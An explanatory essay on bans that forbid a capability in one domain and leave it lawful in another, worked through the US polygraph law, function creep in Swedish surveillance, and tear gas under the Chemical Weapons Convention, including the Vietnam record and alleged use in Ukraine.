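# Bans that cover one domain and leave the capability legal in another

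## Banning a use and banning a capability

A domain-scoped ban forbids a capability in one setting, or for one purpose, user or target, and leaves it lawful elsewhere. For example, soldiers may not fight with tear gas, but police may use it on crowds. Expanding bullets, which flatten or open in the body, are unlawful in war but common in police pistols. A government may be barred from buying one firm's spyware but still be free to hack phones by other means. A capability ban goes further and forbids making, holding or supplying the thing for any purpose.

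Lawmakers have started to write AI rules that ban a use but leave the capability legal. The EU's AI Act forbids most emotion-recognition software in workplaces and schools, but shops may still use it on customers. Governments have imposed similar bans on chemicals, bullets, drugs and machines for more than a century, so there is a record to consult on whether such a rule can work while the capability stays on sale for other uses.

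### How the wording differs

The quickest way to tell a capability ban from a use ban is to look at the verbs, because a capability ban prohibits many activities besides use. The standard example is the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, usually called the Mine Ban Treaty or the Ottawa Treaty. Under its text, the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, each member state undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer such mines, or to help anyone else do so. Members have four years to destroy the stocks they already hold. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total.

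Even this treaty has gaps. A state may keep some mines for training people to find and clear them, but only "the minimum number absolutely necessary". The definition also excludes mines set off by vehicles, even those with a device that explodes when someone tampers with them. This second gap depends on the weapon's design, not on who uses it. The treaty applies equally to an army and a police force, and to a private firm once a member writes the treaty into its own law. Canada's version, published by Justice Canada, begins its list of prohibitions with "No person shall" and also binds the government.

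The US *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* makes it unlawful for an employer to "require, request, suggest, or cause" a worker or job applicant to take a lie-detector test, or to punish anyone for refusing. It does not forbid building, selling, owning or learning to run a polygraph. Even the Act's definition of a polygraph depends on use. An instrument that records pulse, breathing and sweat counts as one only if somebody uses the readings to judge a person's honesty, so the Act does not cover the same sensors when a hospital uses them to monitor a patient.

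Four things can carry the scope of a ban like this one:

- Setting, the place or situation: tear gas is unlawful as a method of warfare (that is, against an adversary in the fighting itself) and lawful for riot control.
- Purpose: a US drug distributor may polygraph a worker to investigate missing stock, but not for a routine check on the honesty of its staff.
- User: a city police department may polygraph its applicants and a supermarket may not.
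- Target: a Swedish law of the 1970s allowed preventive phone-tapping of suspected foreign terrorists whom the state could not deport, and of nobody else.

Most real rules combine these kinds of limits, which matters because some are much easier to check from outside than others. An outsider can easily distinguish a police department from a supermarket, but has to find out an employer's intent to know whether it was investigating a specific suspicion or searching for any wrongdoing it could find.

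### A worked example: the polygraph law

In 1987 a college student named Shama Holleman took a part-time job as a cashier at a New York department store. Time's *Honestly, Can We Trust You?* recounts that after a month as a model employee she lost the job over a polygraph result. The Act addresses cases like hers. Its stated aim is to prevent "the denial of employment opportunities", and the machine's unreliability was an important reason for passing it, as Rutbeck-Goldman (2017) explains in *An "Unfair and Cruel Weapon"*. So the ban protects workers' livelihoods from an unreliable machine but does not try to rid the country of it.

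The exemptions are long, and they do not all work alike.

| Who may test | Whom | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, state and local government | Its own staff and applicants | None in the Act |
| Federal agencies doing intelligence or counterintelligence work | Certain contractors, consultants and their staff | None beyond the security function |
| Private security firms | Applicants who would guard sensitive sites, money or valuables | Polygraph only, with safeguards; the result cannot be the sole ground for rejection |
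| Firms that handle controlled drugs | Applicants with direct access to the drugs; employees during an investigation | The same |
| Any other private employer | An employee under reasonable suspicion over a specific loss | Polygraph only, with safeguards, a written statement of the grounds and further evidence before any sanction |

The safeguards are fairly demanding. The person can stop the test at any time and must see every question in advance. Examiners may not ask about religion, politics, sexual behaviour, union activity or views on race. A test must last at least 90 minutes, and an examiner may complete no more than five in a day, which rules out mass screening of cashiers. None of these rules apply to government employers, so an applicant to a pharmaceutical warehouse has rights under the Act that an applicant to the FBI lacks.

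That is hard to reconcile with unreliability as the reason for the ban, since a polygraph is no more accurate when the federal government uses it. National security might justify accepting more false alarms, but a bad test also passes people it should catch, and Rutbeck-Goldman argues that supervisors may then watch those people less closely. Politics probably explains part of the boundary. *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988), a memo from the CIA's congressional liaison office, records the votes (69 to 27 in the Senate, 254 to 158 in the House) and notes that the conference report could deal with any concerns that the agency's own exemptions had not already met. The memo shows that the CIA, which had a strong interest in the polygraph, saw little to worry about in the bill that both houses had passed, but it does not show whether the agency would have fought a wider one.

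The people the ban leaves unprotected are mostly applicants for public jobs. Congress exempted the federal government and later expanded testing to recruits for Customs and Border Protection, which polices the US border. Rutbeck-Goldman calls the innocent people who fail an "invisible community" and suggests, more tentatively, that racial minorities may make up a large part of it. State agencies also test applicants. The Washington State Patrol gave 5,746 tests to would-be recruits between late 2011 and April 2017, according to figures from the journalist Mark Harris reproduced in *Mark Harris on Law Enforcement Pre-Employment Polygraph Screening*. Across the agencies he examined, results differed vastly depending on the examiner. Congress has narrowed the exemption once, with a 1995 law that extended the protections to legislative staff. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Protection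 from Polygraph Testing* (1996) implements that law. The current federal regulation, eCFR's *Application of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1991), still exempts federal, state and local government employers.

*Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (Cross, 1989) puts the share of tests that the Act eliminated at 85 percent. By that measure the law was very effective, but polygraph suppliers survived on their remaining customers. The Wired article *An Eye Scanning Lie Detector Is Forging a Dystopian Future*, written at least 25 years after the ban, describes polygraph testing as a $2 billion industry in the United States, with wide use in government hiring. Polygraphs also have buyers outside hiring, so the exemption cannot account for the whole sum. The article also covers EyeDetect, an eye-scanning lie detector that the startup Converus released in 2014 and that local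 and federal agencies already use on applicants. A ban on the capability would have left neither product with a lawful customer.

Private employers turned to paper-and-pencil "integrity tests", which the Act did not cover because it applies only to devices, "whether mechanical or electrical". FindLaw, a legal information site, cites an estimate that by 1990 some 6,000 organisations were giving up to 5 million of these tests a year. *Honesty Testing* (1991), an article in the journal *Law and Inequality*, judged that they had "effectively filled the void left by the outlawed lie detector". The article also points out that they cost much less than a polygraph, so they might have spread without the ban, if more slowly. *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, reported that employers were thought to use them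 mostly for less-skilled, non-managerial jobs like Holleman's. Massachusetts closed the gap with a law that defines what it bans by function. It forbids any written technique that yields a diagnostic opinion of honesty, and FindLaw remarks that the wording is broad enough that it may cover more than integrity tests.

### Licences, weak enforcement and borders

A capability can also be legal for some people and illegal for others, or formally banned but still common. These arrangements are easy to confuse with a ban that covers one domain, but they fail for different reasons.

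A licence sets conditions that anyone may try to meet. Under the polygraph law, for example, when a private employer tests under an exemption, the examiner must hold a state licence if the state requires one. The ban sets no such conditions for a supermarket that wants to screen every applicant, so hiring a better examiner would not make the screening legal.

Weak enforcement means that people break a rule that plainly covers them. Ukraine belongs to the mine treaty, but it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which the treaty does not allow. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report, the annual Landmine Monitor also found Ukraine using anti-personnel mines, and that use breaches the treaty. But a sheriff's office that polygraphs a recruit does not break the Act, so enforcing the Act more strictly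 would change nothing.

Other rules stop at a border. Russia never joined the mine treaty, so its mines in Ukraine do not violate it, though they may break other laws. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left, the first withdrawals to take effect according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), and 162 countries remain bound. Within each of those countries, the ban is as complete as before. A ban is domain-scoped if the act becomes lawful when only the setting, purpose, user or target changes and the country and its law stay the same.

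### How the permitted use can undermine the ban

A ban limited to one domain has weak points that a capability ban mostly lacks, because the capability stays lawful elsewhere. One is leakage, in which people use the capability in the forbidden domain by drawing on supplies, skills or products kept for the permitted one. Congress evidently anticipated this with the polygraph. A private employer may not use, accept or even ask about the results of any lie-detector test, so a shop cannot rely on a test that an applicant failed when applying to a police department. The Act also limits whom an examiner may tell.

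Relabelling means continuing a forbidden activity under the name of a permitted purpose. An employer who wanted to screen the whole staff could announce a theft investigation and test everyone. To prevent this, the Act requires a signed statement that identifies the specific loss and the grounds for suspecting the particular employee being tested. The employer must keep the statement for three years. Employers who switched to integrity tests were not relabelling, because they had stopped doing what the law forbade and started doing something it did not mention.

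The remaining danger is legitimacy transfer, the argument that something lawful in one domain cannot be wrong in another. *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks*, by the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi (Verfassungsblog, 2022), traces a good example, Sweden's 1973 law on tapping the phones of deportable foreigners. The law reached at most about three people in a typical year, and its drafters called it a departure from normal safeguards, acceptable only because the group was so small. After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending it to citizens and concluded that further exceptions were "out of the question". In 2007, after the September 11, Madrid and London attacks, the government did extend preventive surveillance to the wider public, and it cited the old law as proof that the new powers were not unprecedented.

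An inconsistent ban can also be used to argue for a wider one. Rutbeck-Goldman quotes the campaign site AntiPolygraph.org, which argues that Congress should extend the 1988 protections to all Americans because the National Academy of Sciences found polygraph screening invalid. On this view, a test too poor for screening cashiers is also too poor for screening border guards. The inconsistency therefore creates pressure to extend either the ban or the permission, and the outcome depends on politics. The permission spread in Sweden, while the United States has extended the protection once, to the staff of Congress.

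### Function creep, and whether it is an exception

Naarttijärvi describes the Swedish reforms as function creep, the usual term for the gradual, contested expansion of a system beyond the purpose it was accepted for. He distinguishes this from what he calls safeguard rollbacks, in which the purpose stays the same but the protections weaken. Sweden also rolled back safeguards. In 2015, for example, it lowered the level of suspicion its security service needed before watching someone.

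The term "function creep" appears in hundreds of publications a year, but it long lacked a definition. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system. The "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do. The change is "imperceptibly transformative" because each step looks like a little more of the same, yet the system ends up doing something different in kind. It is "contestable" because people accepted the old activity and nobody asked them about the new one. Koops adds that people who use the term in a debate are asserting that a seemingly gradual extension includes a change in kind, and demanding an argument about that change. The definition covers only data-processing systems, so the term applies to a stock of chemicals or veterinary drugs only in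 its looser everyday sense.

Arif Kornweitz, a researcher on AI ethics, thinks this picture is wrong for algorithmic systems. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz argues that these systems "are built to be repurposed", so creep is how they normally work, and calling it an exception flatters the people who claim to control them. A system that checks workers' badges at the gate can soon track attendance or detect who is wearing a face mask. Legal limits on purpose exist, notably the EU data protection rule against processing personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose it was collected for. But Kornweitz notes that what counts as incompatible is often unclear, and that police and intelligence agencies can override the limit on security grounds.

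This seems right as a description of the technology, but it is a weaker objection to Koops than it looks, because his definition does not require creep to be rare. Repurposing can happen every week and still be contestable every time. It is a stronger objection to the hope that a boundary, once drawn, will mostly hold without enforcement, because if nothing in the system's design ties it to the permitted purpose, only the rule and the people enforcing it do.

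Kornweitz discusses a proposal by Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou to design a police prediction system so that it pauses whenever a new use might not fit its original purpose and waits for a human to clear that use. He objects that a pause can also do harm, for instance to someone who needs the system to process their data before an office will issue their documents.

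## Tear gas in war and in policing

A tear gas grenade works the same way whether a soldier or a police officer throws it, so only a rule can confine it to one use. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it. CS and the older CN, two of the most common kinds of tear gas, burn the eyes, skin and airways badly enough to make people flee.

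An earlier treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, had banned the use of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" in war. Most governments took "other" to include tear gas. In the 1960s and 1970s the United States, Britain, Australia and Portugal disputed that reading, as the legal article *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2017) recounts. The Convention's drafters settled the point in Article I(5), under which each member undertakes "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare".

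### One grenade in three settings

Read alone, Article I(5) bans only a use. A government could fill warehouses with tear gas shells and break no rule until it fired one. Some American officials took roughly this view when the Senate was considering the treaty in 1994. Chayes, Meselson and Smith, in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, a paper written that June by two Harvard professors and a lawyer, argued that the rest of the text rules it out. Their argument depends on four provisions:

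1. Article II(2) counts a substance as a toxic chemical if it can cause even "temporary incapacitation".
2. Article II(7) defines a riot control agent as a chemical that is on none of the treaty's schedules (its lists of controlled substances) and that quickly irritates or disables people, with effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Any such chemical incapacitates people temporarily, so it is also a toxic chemical.
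3. Article II(1)(a), the general purpose criterion, makes every toxic chemical a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Even then, the types and quantities have to fit the purpose.
4. Article II(9) lists the permitted purposes. Paragraph (c) allows military purposes that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare, and paragraph (d) allows "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes".

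The Chemical Weapons Convention bars its members from making, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons. It therefore bans the capability itself for any toxic chemical that has no permitted purpose. Tear gas has a permitted purpose in policing, so the ban covers it only in war.

A CS hand grenade in a police armoury is lawful under Article II(9)(d) of the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a hand grenade is a suitable type of device for dispersing a riot. The government must declare that it holds CS for riot control, but not how much it holds.

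Chayes and colleagues find that an army guarding prisoners of war may lawfully use tear gas if the prisoners riot, on two grounds. First, prisoners are no longer combatants, so gassing them advances no specific military objective and II(9)(c) covers it. Second, keeping order in a camp is law enforcement, provided the army has the legal authority to enforce its law there. The 2017 article reaches the same conclusion and adds that a prisoner who murders a guard can face an ordinary criminal trial, which shows that the relationship between them is no longer one of combat.

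The same grenade is a chemical weapon when soldiers use it against a trench. They want its toxic effect on enemy combatants, and that is a method of warfare whatever else they hope to achieve. Chayes and colleagues refuse to consider the defence that the gas was meant to spare enemy lives, because the soldiers would still be trying to harass or immobilise the enemy, and because allowing the defence would encourage "self-serving claims". Under their guidelines, no act counts as law enforcement if it would otherwise be a method of warfare. Without this rule, a government fighting a civil war could describe every attack as enforcement of its national law.

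The trench grenade is illegal before anyone throws it, because its status depends on what its owner intends to do with it. An inspector who opened the crate would learn little about that intent, since the same hand grenade suits all three settings. The purpose of larger munitions is easier to infer. Chayes and colleagues consider a stockpile of howitzer shells filled with tear gas. A few shells might serve to train troops in protective gear, but no police force needs artillery. None of the permitted purposes therefore covers the stockpile, and the shells are chemical weapons even if nobody ever fires them.

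Turkey accepted that reasoning in practice. In 2010, at an arms fair in Cape Town, researchers found a Turkish state-owned manufacturer promoting a 120 mm mortar round filled with CS, with a range of just over 8 kilometres. Turkey's ambassador to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, confirmed that the treaty prohibited such rounds, and Turkey reported destroying them. Crowley (2016), in *Perilous Paths*, calls this a powerful precedent but notes that the OPCW has no procedure for deciding which delivery systems the treaty prohibits. Russian companies had advertised tear gas mortar shells and 500-kilogram cluster bombs, and as of 2016 outsiders did not know whether production continued.

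### Does battle make the gas more dangerous?

One justification for treating soldiers and police differently is dose. Toxicologists measure exposure to a gas by multiplying its concentration in the air by the time a person breathes it. Ten minutes at one concentration counts the same as one minute at ten times that concentration. The 2017 article collects estimates of the doses that incapacitate and kill half of the people exposed, in milligram-minutes per cubic metre:

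| Agent | Incapacitating dose | Lethal dose | Smallest ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS | 0.1 to 10 | 25,000 to 60,000 | 2,500 |
| CN | 20 to 40 | 8,500 to 11,000 | about 210 |
| Sarin, a nerve agent | 35 | 70 | 2 |

A margin of 2,500 is ample in the open air. Suppose a grenade releases 125 grams of CS into a cloud 50 metres long, 40 metres wide and 5 metres high. If the gas mixes evenly, each cubic metre holds 12.5 milligrams. A person in the cloud would pass the top of the incapacitating range in less than a minute, but would have to stay for about 33 hours to reach the lowest lethal dose. In a closed shelter of 10 cubic metres, the same 125 grams would be a thousand times more concentrated, and a person would reach that lethal dose in two minutes.

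American forces in Vietnam used CS in enclosed spaces, throwing M7 tear gas grenades into bunkers and blowing CS into tunnels with the M106 "Mity Mite", a machine derived from a crop sprayer. The legal scholar Wil Verwey calculated that an M7 would produce a lethal dose in a 10-cubic-metre shelter in under two minutes, and that the sprayer would do so in a 200-cubic-metre tunnel in one minute. Soldiers rarely knew how large a tunnel was, so they guessed how much to use. Alje Vennema, a doctor who worked in Vietnam from 1965 to 1967, treated twenty to thirty people one day who had breathed high concentrations of CS, and half of them died of fluid in the lungs. This is only one doctor's account, but it is consistent with Verwey's calculations.

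The Americans also fired CS over long distances. A 155 mm shell, the XM631, carried almost 9 kilograms of it, and the XM925 bomb, dropped from helicopters, carried 36. Near the point of impact, either could produce a lethal dose within a minute, too fast for anyone to get away. Some of the gas was adamsite, a First World War irritant that police forces had given up because it was too dangerous. American troops had instructions not to use it "in an operation where deaths were not acceptable", while the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was telling the public that the agents in Vietnam were the ones police used everywhere.

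Differences in dose are a good reason to ban gas in tunnels and in shells, but a weaker reason for a rule that depends on who uses it. A soldier who throws one CS grenade at an open trench may expose the enemy to no more gas than a demonstrator breathes. Police use of tear gas can also kill. In August 2013, Egyptian security forces fired it into a van full of detained Muslim Brotherhood supporters, and 37 people died. At least six people have died since the 1950s after exposure to CN in enclosed places. A rule based purely on dose would forbid everyone to use gas in closed spaces but would allow soldiers to use it against an open trench.

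The argument for the existing rule is that a ban on military use covers most of the dangerous cases. Soldiers under fire take shelter, so an army that uses gas will usually want to use it in bunkers, while police mostly use it in streets. But this argument relies on a generalisation about how armies and police behave, and the police record is not reassuring. Crowley cites a study that found human rights violations involving riot control agents in at least 95 countries or territories between 2009 and 2013. Police use of excessive amounts also appears to breach the treaty's limit on types and quantities, yet no member had publicly raised such a case at the OPCW.

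The dose argument does not address an objection that Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, raised in February 2003. He complained that the law let American soldiers shoot people dead in situations where it would not let them use tear gas. This would be a serious point if gas replaced bullets, but in practice armies have often used gas to drive people out of cover and then killed them with other weapons. The relevant comparison is therefore between bullets alone and bullets plus gas, which makes the case for gas much weaker.

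### Does tear gas lead to worse gas?

The other justification is escalation. Verwey distinguished two forms of it in 1977. In one-sided escalation, an army that has begun with tear gas moves on to lethal chemicals. Tear gas acts as a threshold: once soldiers have got used to gas, and perhaps seen it kill, the next step is easier. Four wars fit the pattern:

- Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936
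- Japan's invasion of China in 1937
- Egypt's intervention in the Yemeni civil war between 1962 and 1967
- the Iran–Iraq war of 1980 to 1988

In each of them irritants came before mustard gas, nerve agents or other lethal chemicals.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all four cases are wars in which escalation happened. To know whether tear gas makes escalation more likely, one would also have to count the wars in which an army used tear gas and stopped there. In Vietnam, for example, the United States used CS on a large scale for years and did not go on to nerve agents. Crowley mentions two more possible cases, alleged American use to clear caves in Afghanistan and alleged Turkish use against Kurdish fighters, and neither is known to have led to anything worse. The order of events also doesn't prove that tear gas caused the escalation, because a government that already intends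 to use mustard gas may well try something milder first.

Two-sided escalation can happen without any such intention. One army uses tear gas, and the other believes it is under attack with something lethal and replies in kind. A high dose of a riot control agent can produce symptoms like those of a low dose of nerve agent, and troops in combat are, as the political scientist Richard Price put it, "not going to sit around testing what kind of gas it is". Even governments with time to investigate can struggle to identify the agent. After an attack in the Syrian city of Homs in December 2012, a leaked State Department cable attributed it to BZ, a hallucinogenic agent that the treaty lists. The next day the US administration said it had been a riot control agent.

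The usual historical example is the First World War. The Trench's 2017 article *From irritant to tear-gas* reports that the Paris police adopted the irritant ethyl bromoacetate in 1912, after long gun battles with a gang of anarchist robbers. French soldiers fired it at the Germans in August 1914, perhaps with launchers borrowed from the police or with grenades that a conscripted policeman brought back from leave. If so, the first modern use of tear gas in war was leakage from policing. According to the article, the attack apparently helped persuade the German general staff to accept industry's proposals for chemical weapons, and in April 1915 German troops released chlorine at Ypres.

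The Trench's history suggests another explanation, however. An 1899 declaration had banned projectiles whose object was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The French had looked for a gas that was neither asphyxiating nor deleterious, and the Germans released chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles. Both had found a gap in the wording, and the Germans could have used theirs whether or not the French had fired first.

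Unlike dose, the risk of two-sided escalation explains why tear gas is banned in war but allowed in policing. Rioters cannot answer tear gas with sarin, and police do not normally have the artillery or aircraft to deliver anything worse. The Dutch army's manuals of 1993 and 2005 give this reason for the ban. But the argument applies only if the enemy has chemical weapons, and far fewer enemies have them now than in 1977. By 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, 72,304 tonnes in all. The risk is now a weaker reason for the ban, but it remains because undeclared stocks may exist and governments can build new ones.

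Chayes and colleagues raise a third argument more briefly, and it seems to hold up better than the other two. If armies could hold tear gas for combat, they would train with it and write it into their doctrine, and other governments would have to guess what else was in the shells. Under a flat ban on using gas against combatants, nobody has to judge doses and motives in the middle of a war. This argument supports a simple rule and doesn't depend on every breach being cruel.

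### The American exceptions

A flat rule still needs an edge, and the United States has drawn its own. In 1975 President Gerald Ford signed Executive Order 11850, which renounced the first use of riot control agents in war but kept four exceptions. The Senate made it a condition of ratifying the Convention that the order stay as it was, and President Bill Clinton assured senators that it would. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* of 2015 repeated the exceptions unchanged. Legal scholars have compared each of them with the treaty:

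| Exception in the order | Chayes and colleagues (1994) | The 2017 article |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Riots in areas under direct US military control, including riots by prisoners of war | Lawful | Lawful |
| (b) Attacks in which the enemy uses civilians as a screen | Breach | Breach |
| (c) Rescue of downed aircrews, passengers and escaping prisoners in remote areas | Lawful in some places, and never against enemy combatants | Breach against enemy forces; lawful against a mob |
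| (d) Protecting convoys behind the front from civil disturbances, terrorists and paramilitaries | Lawful unless the attackers are combatants in a war | Lawful against a mob; breach against an organised armed group |

Exception (b) has the weakest legal basis, although it has the strongest humanitarian appeal. Its supporters would rather use tear gas on a mixed crowd of civilians and combatants than shoot into it. Chayes and colleagues reply that stripping an enemy of cover is a military objective like any other, and that civilians disabled by gas will find it harder to escape the line of fire. They add that the situation is rare and that a humanitarian exception would invite misuse.

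The two analyses of (c) are closer than their conclusions suggest, since in both the answer depends on whether the people being gassed are enemy combatants. They differ on what usually happens during a rescue. The 2017 article assumes that the troops are racing an enemy force to the crash site. On that assumption, the main use of (c) is as unlawful as (b). Chayes and colleagues allow that hostile civilians may surround the crash site, and they concluded in 1994 that the treaty permitted "virtually all" the uses the United States then intended.

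According to the article, the Clinton administration and the Senate both knew that (b) and (c) were incompatible with the treaty. American law still includes them, but under the general rules of state responsibility a country cannot use its own legislation to excuse a breach of international law. In April 2003 President George W. Bush authorised American troops in Iraq to use riot control agents in the circumstances the order describes. Two months earlier his secretary of state had told the UN Security Council that Iraq had chemical weapons. If that had been true, using tear gas on Iraqi soldiers would have risked the retaliation that the ban is supposed to prevent.

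### The record in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia both belong to the Convention, and each accuses the other of using chemicals in the war that began with Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. In 2024 the OPCW described the information from both sides as "insufficiently substantiated", as The Kyiv Independent reported. Since then it has published three reports on technical assistance visits, which Ukraine requested. They concern five incidents in the Dnipropetrovsk region:

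| Report | Incidents | Where laboratories found CS |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 20 September 2024 | A grenade from a trench and the soil beside it |
| February 2025 | 2, 12 and 14 October 2024 | Four grenades, with soil and vegetation from where they lay |
| June 2025 | 28 February 2025 | Two grenades, with soil and vegetation from where they lay |

OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), the last of the three, shows how the inquiries worked. A Ukrainian border guard near the village of Mariivka intercepted the video feed of an approaching drone and recognised his own position in it. His commander shot at the drone from about 30 metres. It came down and burned, and the men who put out the fire saw two grenades beside it. Ukrainian investigators collected samples the next day and filmed the collection. The OPCW team then interviewed six people, checked the date stamps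 on photographs and messages, and sent the samples to two laboratories, which each found CS while working independently of the other.

The weak point is that Ukraine, rather than the OPCW, gathered the samples. The team concluded from the documents, recordings and interviews that nobody had tampered with the samples. Faking all of that evidence would have been difficult, though not impossible. The reports also refer to "opposing troops" without assigning blame, and The Moscow Times (2025) noted that the OPCW had not blamed either country in the February report.

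On 17 November 2026, the OPCW circulated a Ukrainian investigation of the September 2024 incident. The Associated Press called it the first to link the gas to Russia's military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reports that the investigators concluded, based partly on footage from a pro-Russian Telegram channel, that a Mavic 3 drone had dropped a Russian-made grenade on a border guards' observation post. The OPCW's staff found that the Ukrainian procedures met the organization's standards but did not adopt the conclusion.

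Two days later Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian regimental commander, Colonel Petr Popov, as a suspect. They allege that he ordered attacks in which troops dropped at least seven CS grenades on border guards between September 2024 and January 2025. No court has tried him. On 25 November officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop.

Russia denies using prohibited chemical munitions. Its envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, said the 79-page Ukrainian report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*. In September he had questioned the honesty of the OPCW's experts and correctly pointed out that the organisation had still not named a culprit, according to Balakirev (2026), in *В России усомнились в честности экспертов ОЗХО, бравших пробы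 на Украине*, an article for the Russian state outlet Vesti. But in May 2023 a Russian battalion commander, Vladislav Vodolazsky, claimed to have dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian soldiers, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. His claim counts against the denial, because an officer has little reason to invent a treaty breach by his own side unless he does not know it is one.

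#### Ukraine's count

Ukraine alleges thousands more incidents than these five. Ukrinform's *Ukraine joins statement in support of implementation of Chemical Weapons Convention* gave an early total of 4,950 since February 2023. The total reached 10,978 by September 2025 and more than 12,500 by March 2026. Meduza reported the latest figure, about 14,000, in November 2026.

How many of these involved the sort of grenade that police use is unclear, because Ukraine's own statements point in different directions:

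- The Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW's *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine at the 110th session*, from autumn 2025, puts "the overwhelming majority" of cases down to munitions of unspecified type. Slides attached to the same statement name two grenades, the Soviet-era K-51 and the newer Russian RG-Vo, as the "two primary" types.
- The Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW's *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine at the 111th session* (2026), from March, describes drones dropping K-51 and RG-Vo grenades as well as improvised chemical devices, and gives no proportions.
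- In a separate reply to Russia at that session, the Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW mentioned "numerous documented cases" with the two grenades.

These statements can all be true if the two grenades are the main types among the cases where Ukraine could identify anything, and in most cases it could not. If so, nobody can work out from them what share of the 14,000 was tear gas. Some may have involved chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War that is more harmful than tear gas. Ukraine and the United States both accuse Russia of using it, and Ukraine says its own laboratories found traces of it in 2024, but the OPCW's three reports confirm only CS. If the chloropicrin claims are right, Ukraine would be a fifth case for one-sided escalation.

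Ukraine's count is good evidence of what it alleges and of where and when its soldiers reported gas, but poor evidence of the true total, because Ukraine wants other governments to act against Russia and outsiders have examined only a handful of its cases. The trend is also hard to read. Ukraine set up systematic recording in 2023, so some of the early rise must come from better records, although Ukraine attributes the growth to the arrival of the RG-Vo at the end of that year. The medical figures differ too. The autumn 2025 statement gives 2,862 soldiers who sought treatment, while Meduza reports 3,000 incidents in which troops needed it. Still, the laboratory findings and Vodolazsky's claim make it very unlikely that the whole count is invented, so repeated use of tear gas at the front looks well established, though its scale remains uncertain.

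#### Police stock or battlefield weapon?

The K-51 grenade is a case of leakage from policing to war, since the Ukrainian slides describe it as a riot control device that troops now routinely use in combat. The RG-Vo may not have come from policing. According to the slides, the first ones recovered carried 2023 manufacturing marks, and Russia probably designed them for this war as its Soviet stocks ran down. One grenade from October 2024 was marked "RG-Vo 862-2-24". If Ukraine reads such marks correctly, 862 stands for a Russian research institute that makes military pyrotechnics, and 2-24 means February 2024.

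If Russia made these grenades for the front, they were chemical weapons when they left the factory, and the lawful police market supplied at most the chemistry and the know-how. That would breach the general purpose criterion as well as Article I(5). But this would be very hard to prove from the grenade alone, since a small CS canister looks like police equipment. The drone would not prove it either, because by 2015 a South African company was already promoting a riot control drone that could drop up to 48 tear gas grenades on a crowd.

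The ban has changed what governments say about gas, though reports of its use in war have continued. In 1965, American officials openly defended using it in Vietnam by saying that police everywhere used it. Russia denies the attacks and disputes the evidence rather than arguing that tear gas is lawful in a trench. Ukraine says one recovered grenade had most of its factory marks ground off. The rule has also done Russia some diplomatic harm. By autumn 2025, Russia had twice failed to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council.

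### Stretching "law enforcement"

What counts as a permitted use can also change. On 26 October 2002, Russian special forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre, where armed Chechen separatists were holding about 900 hostages. The forces filled the building with a chemical that put people to sleep, then went in and shot all the separatists. Most of the hostages survived, but the chemical killed more than 120 of them, roughly one in eight. Russia has never disclosed what the chemical was, though it was apparently a derivative of the anaesthetic fentanyl.

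The Moscow operation sounds like law enforcement, since it was police work in Russia's own capital. Article II(9)(d) permits law enforcement "including" riot control, which suggests that the category is wider than riots. On that reading, a government could use chemicals much stronger than tear gas against criminals. It would not have to declare a sedative held for this purpose, because the treaty requires members to declare only the chemicals they hold for riot control. Chayes and colleagues had seen the problem eight years earlier. They argued that only riot control agents are of a "type" consistent with law enforcement, with an exception for carrying out a court's death sentence. Their rule about combatants might also have prohibited the Moscow operation. Russia was fighting a war in Chechnya, and if the hostage-takers belonged to one side of it, the gas was arguably a method of warfare.

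Supporters of such weapons point to sieges like this one, where the police need to disable everyone at once, before a hostage-taker can react, and tear gas cannot do that. The objection is again the dose, and it is much stronger here than against a grenade in an open trench. ICRC's *Toxic chemicals as weapons for law enforcement*, which states the Red Cross position, explains that an anaesthetist weighs the patient, checks for allergies and watches each breath because the gap between a sedating dose and a lethal one is very small. Nobody can do this for 900 people in a theatre. The British Medical Association, which Crowley quotes, concluded that a drug that could incapacitate people in such a situation without risk of death "does not exist and is unlikely to in the foreseeable future".

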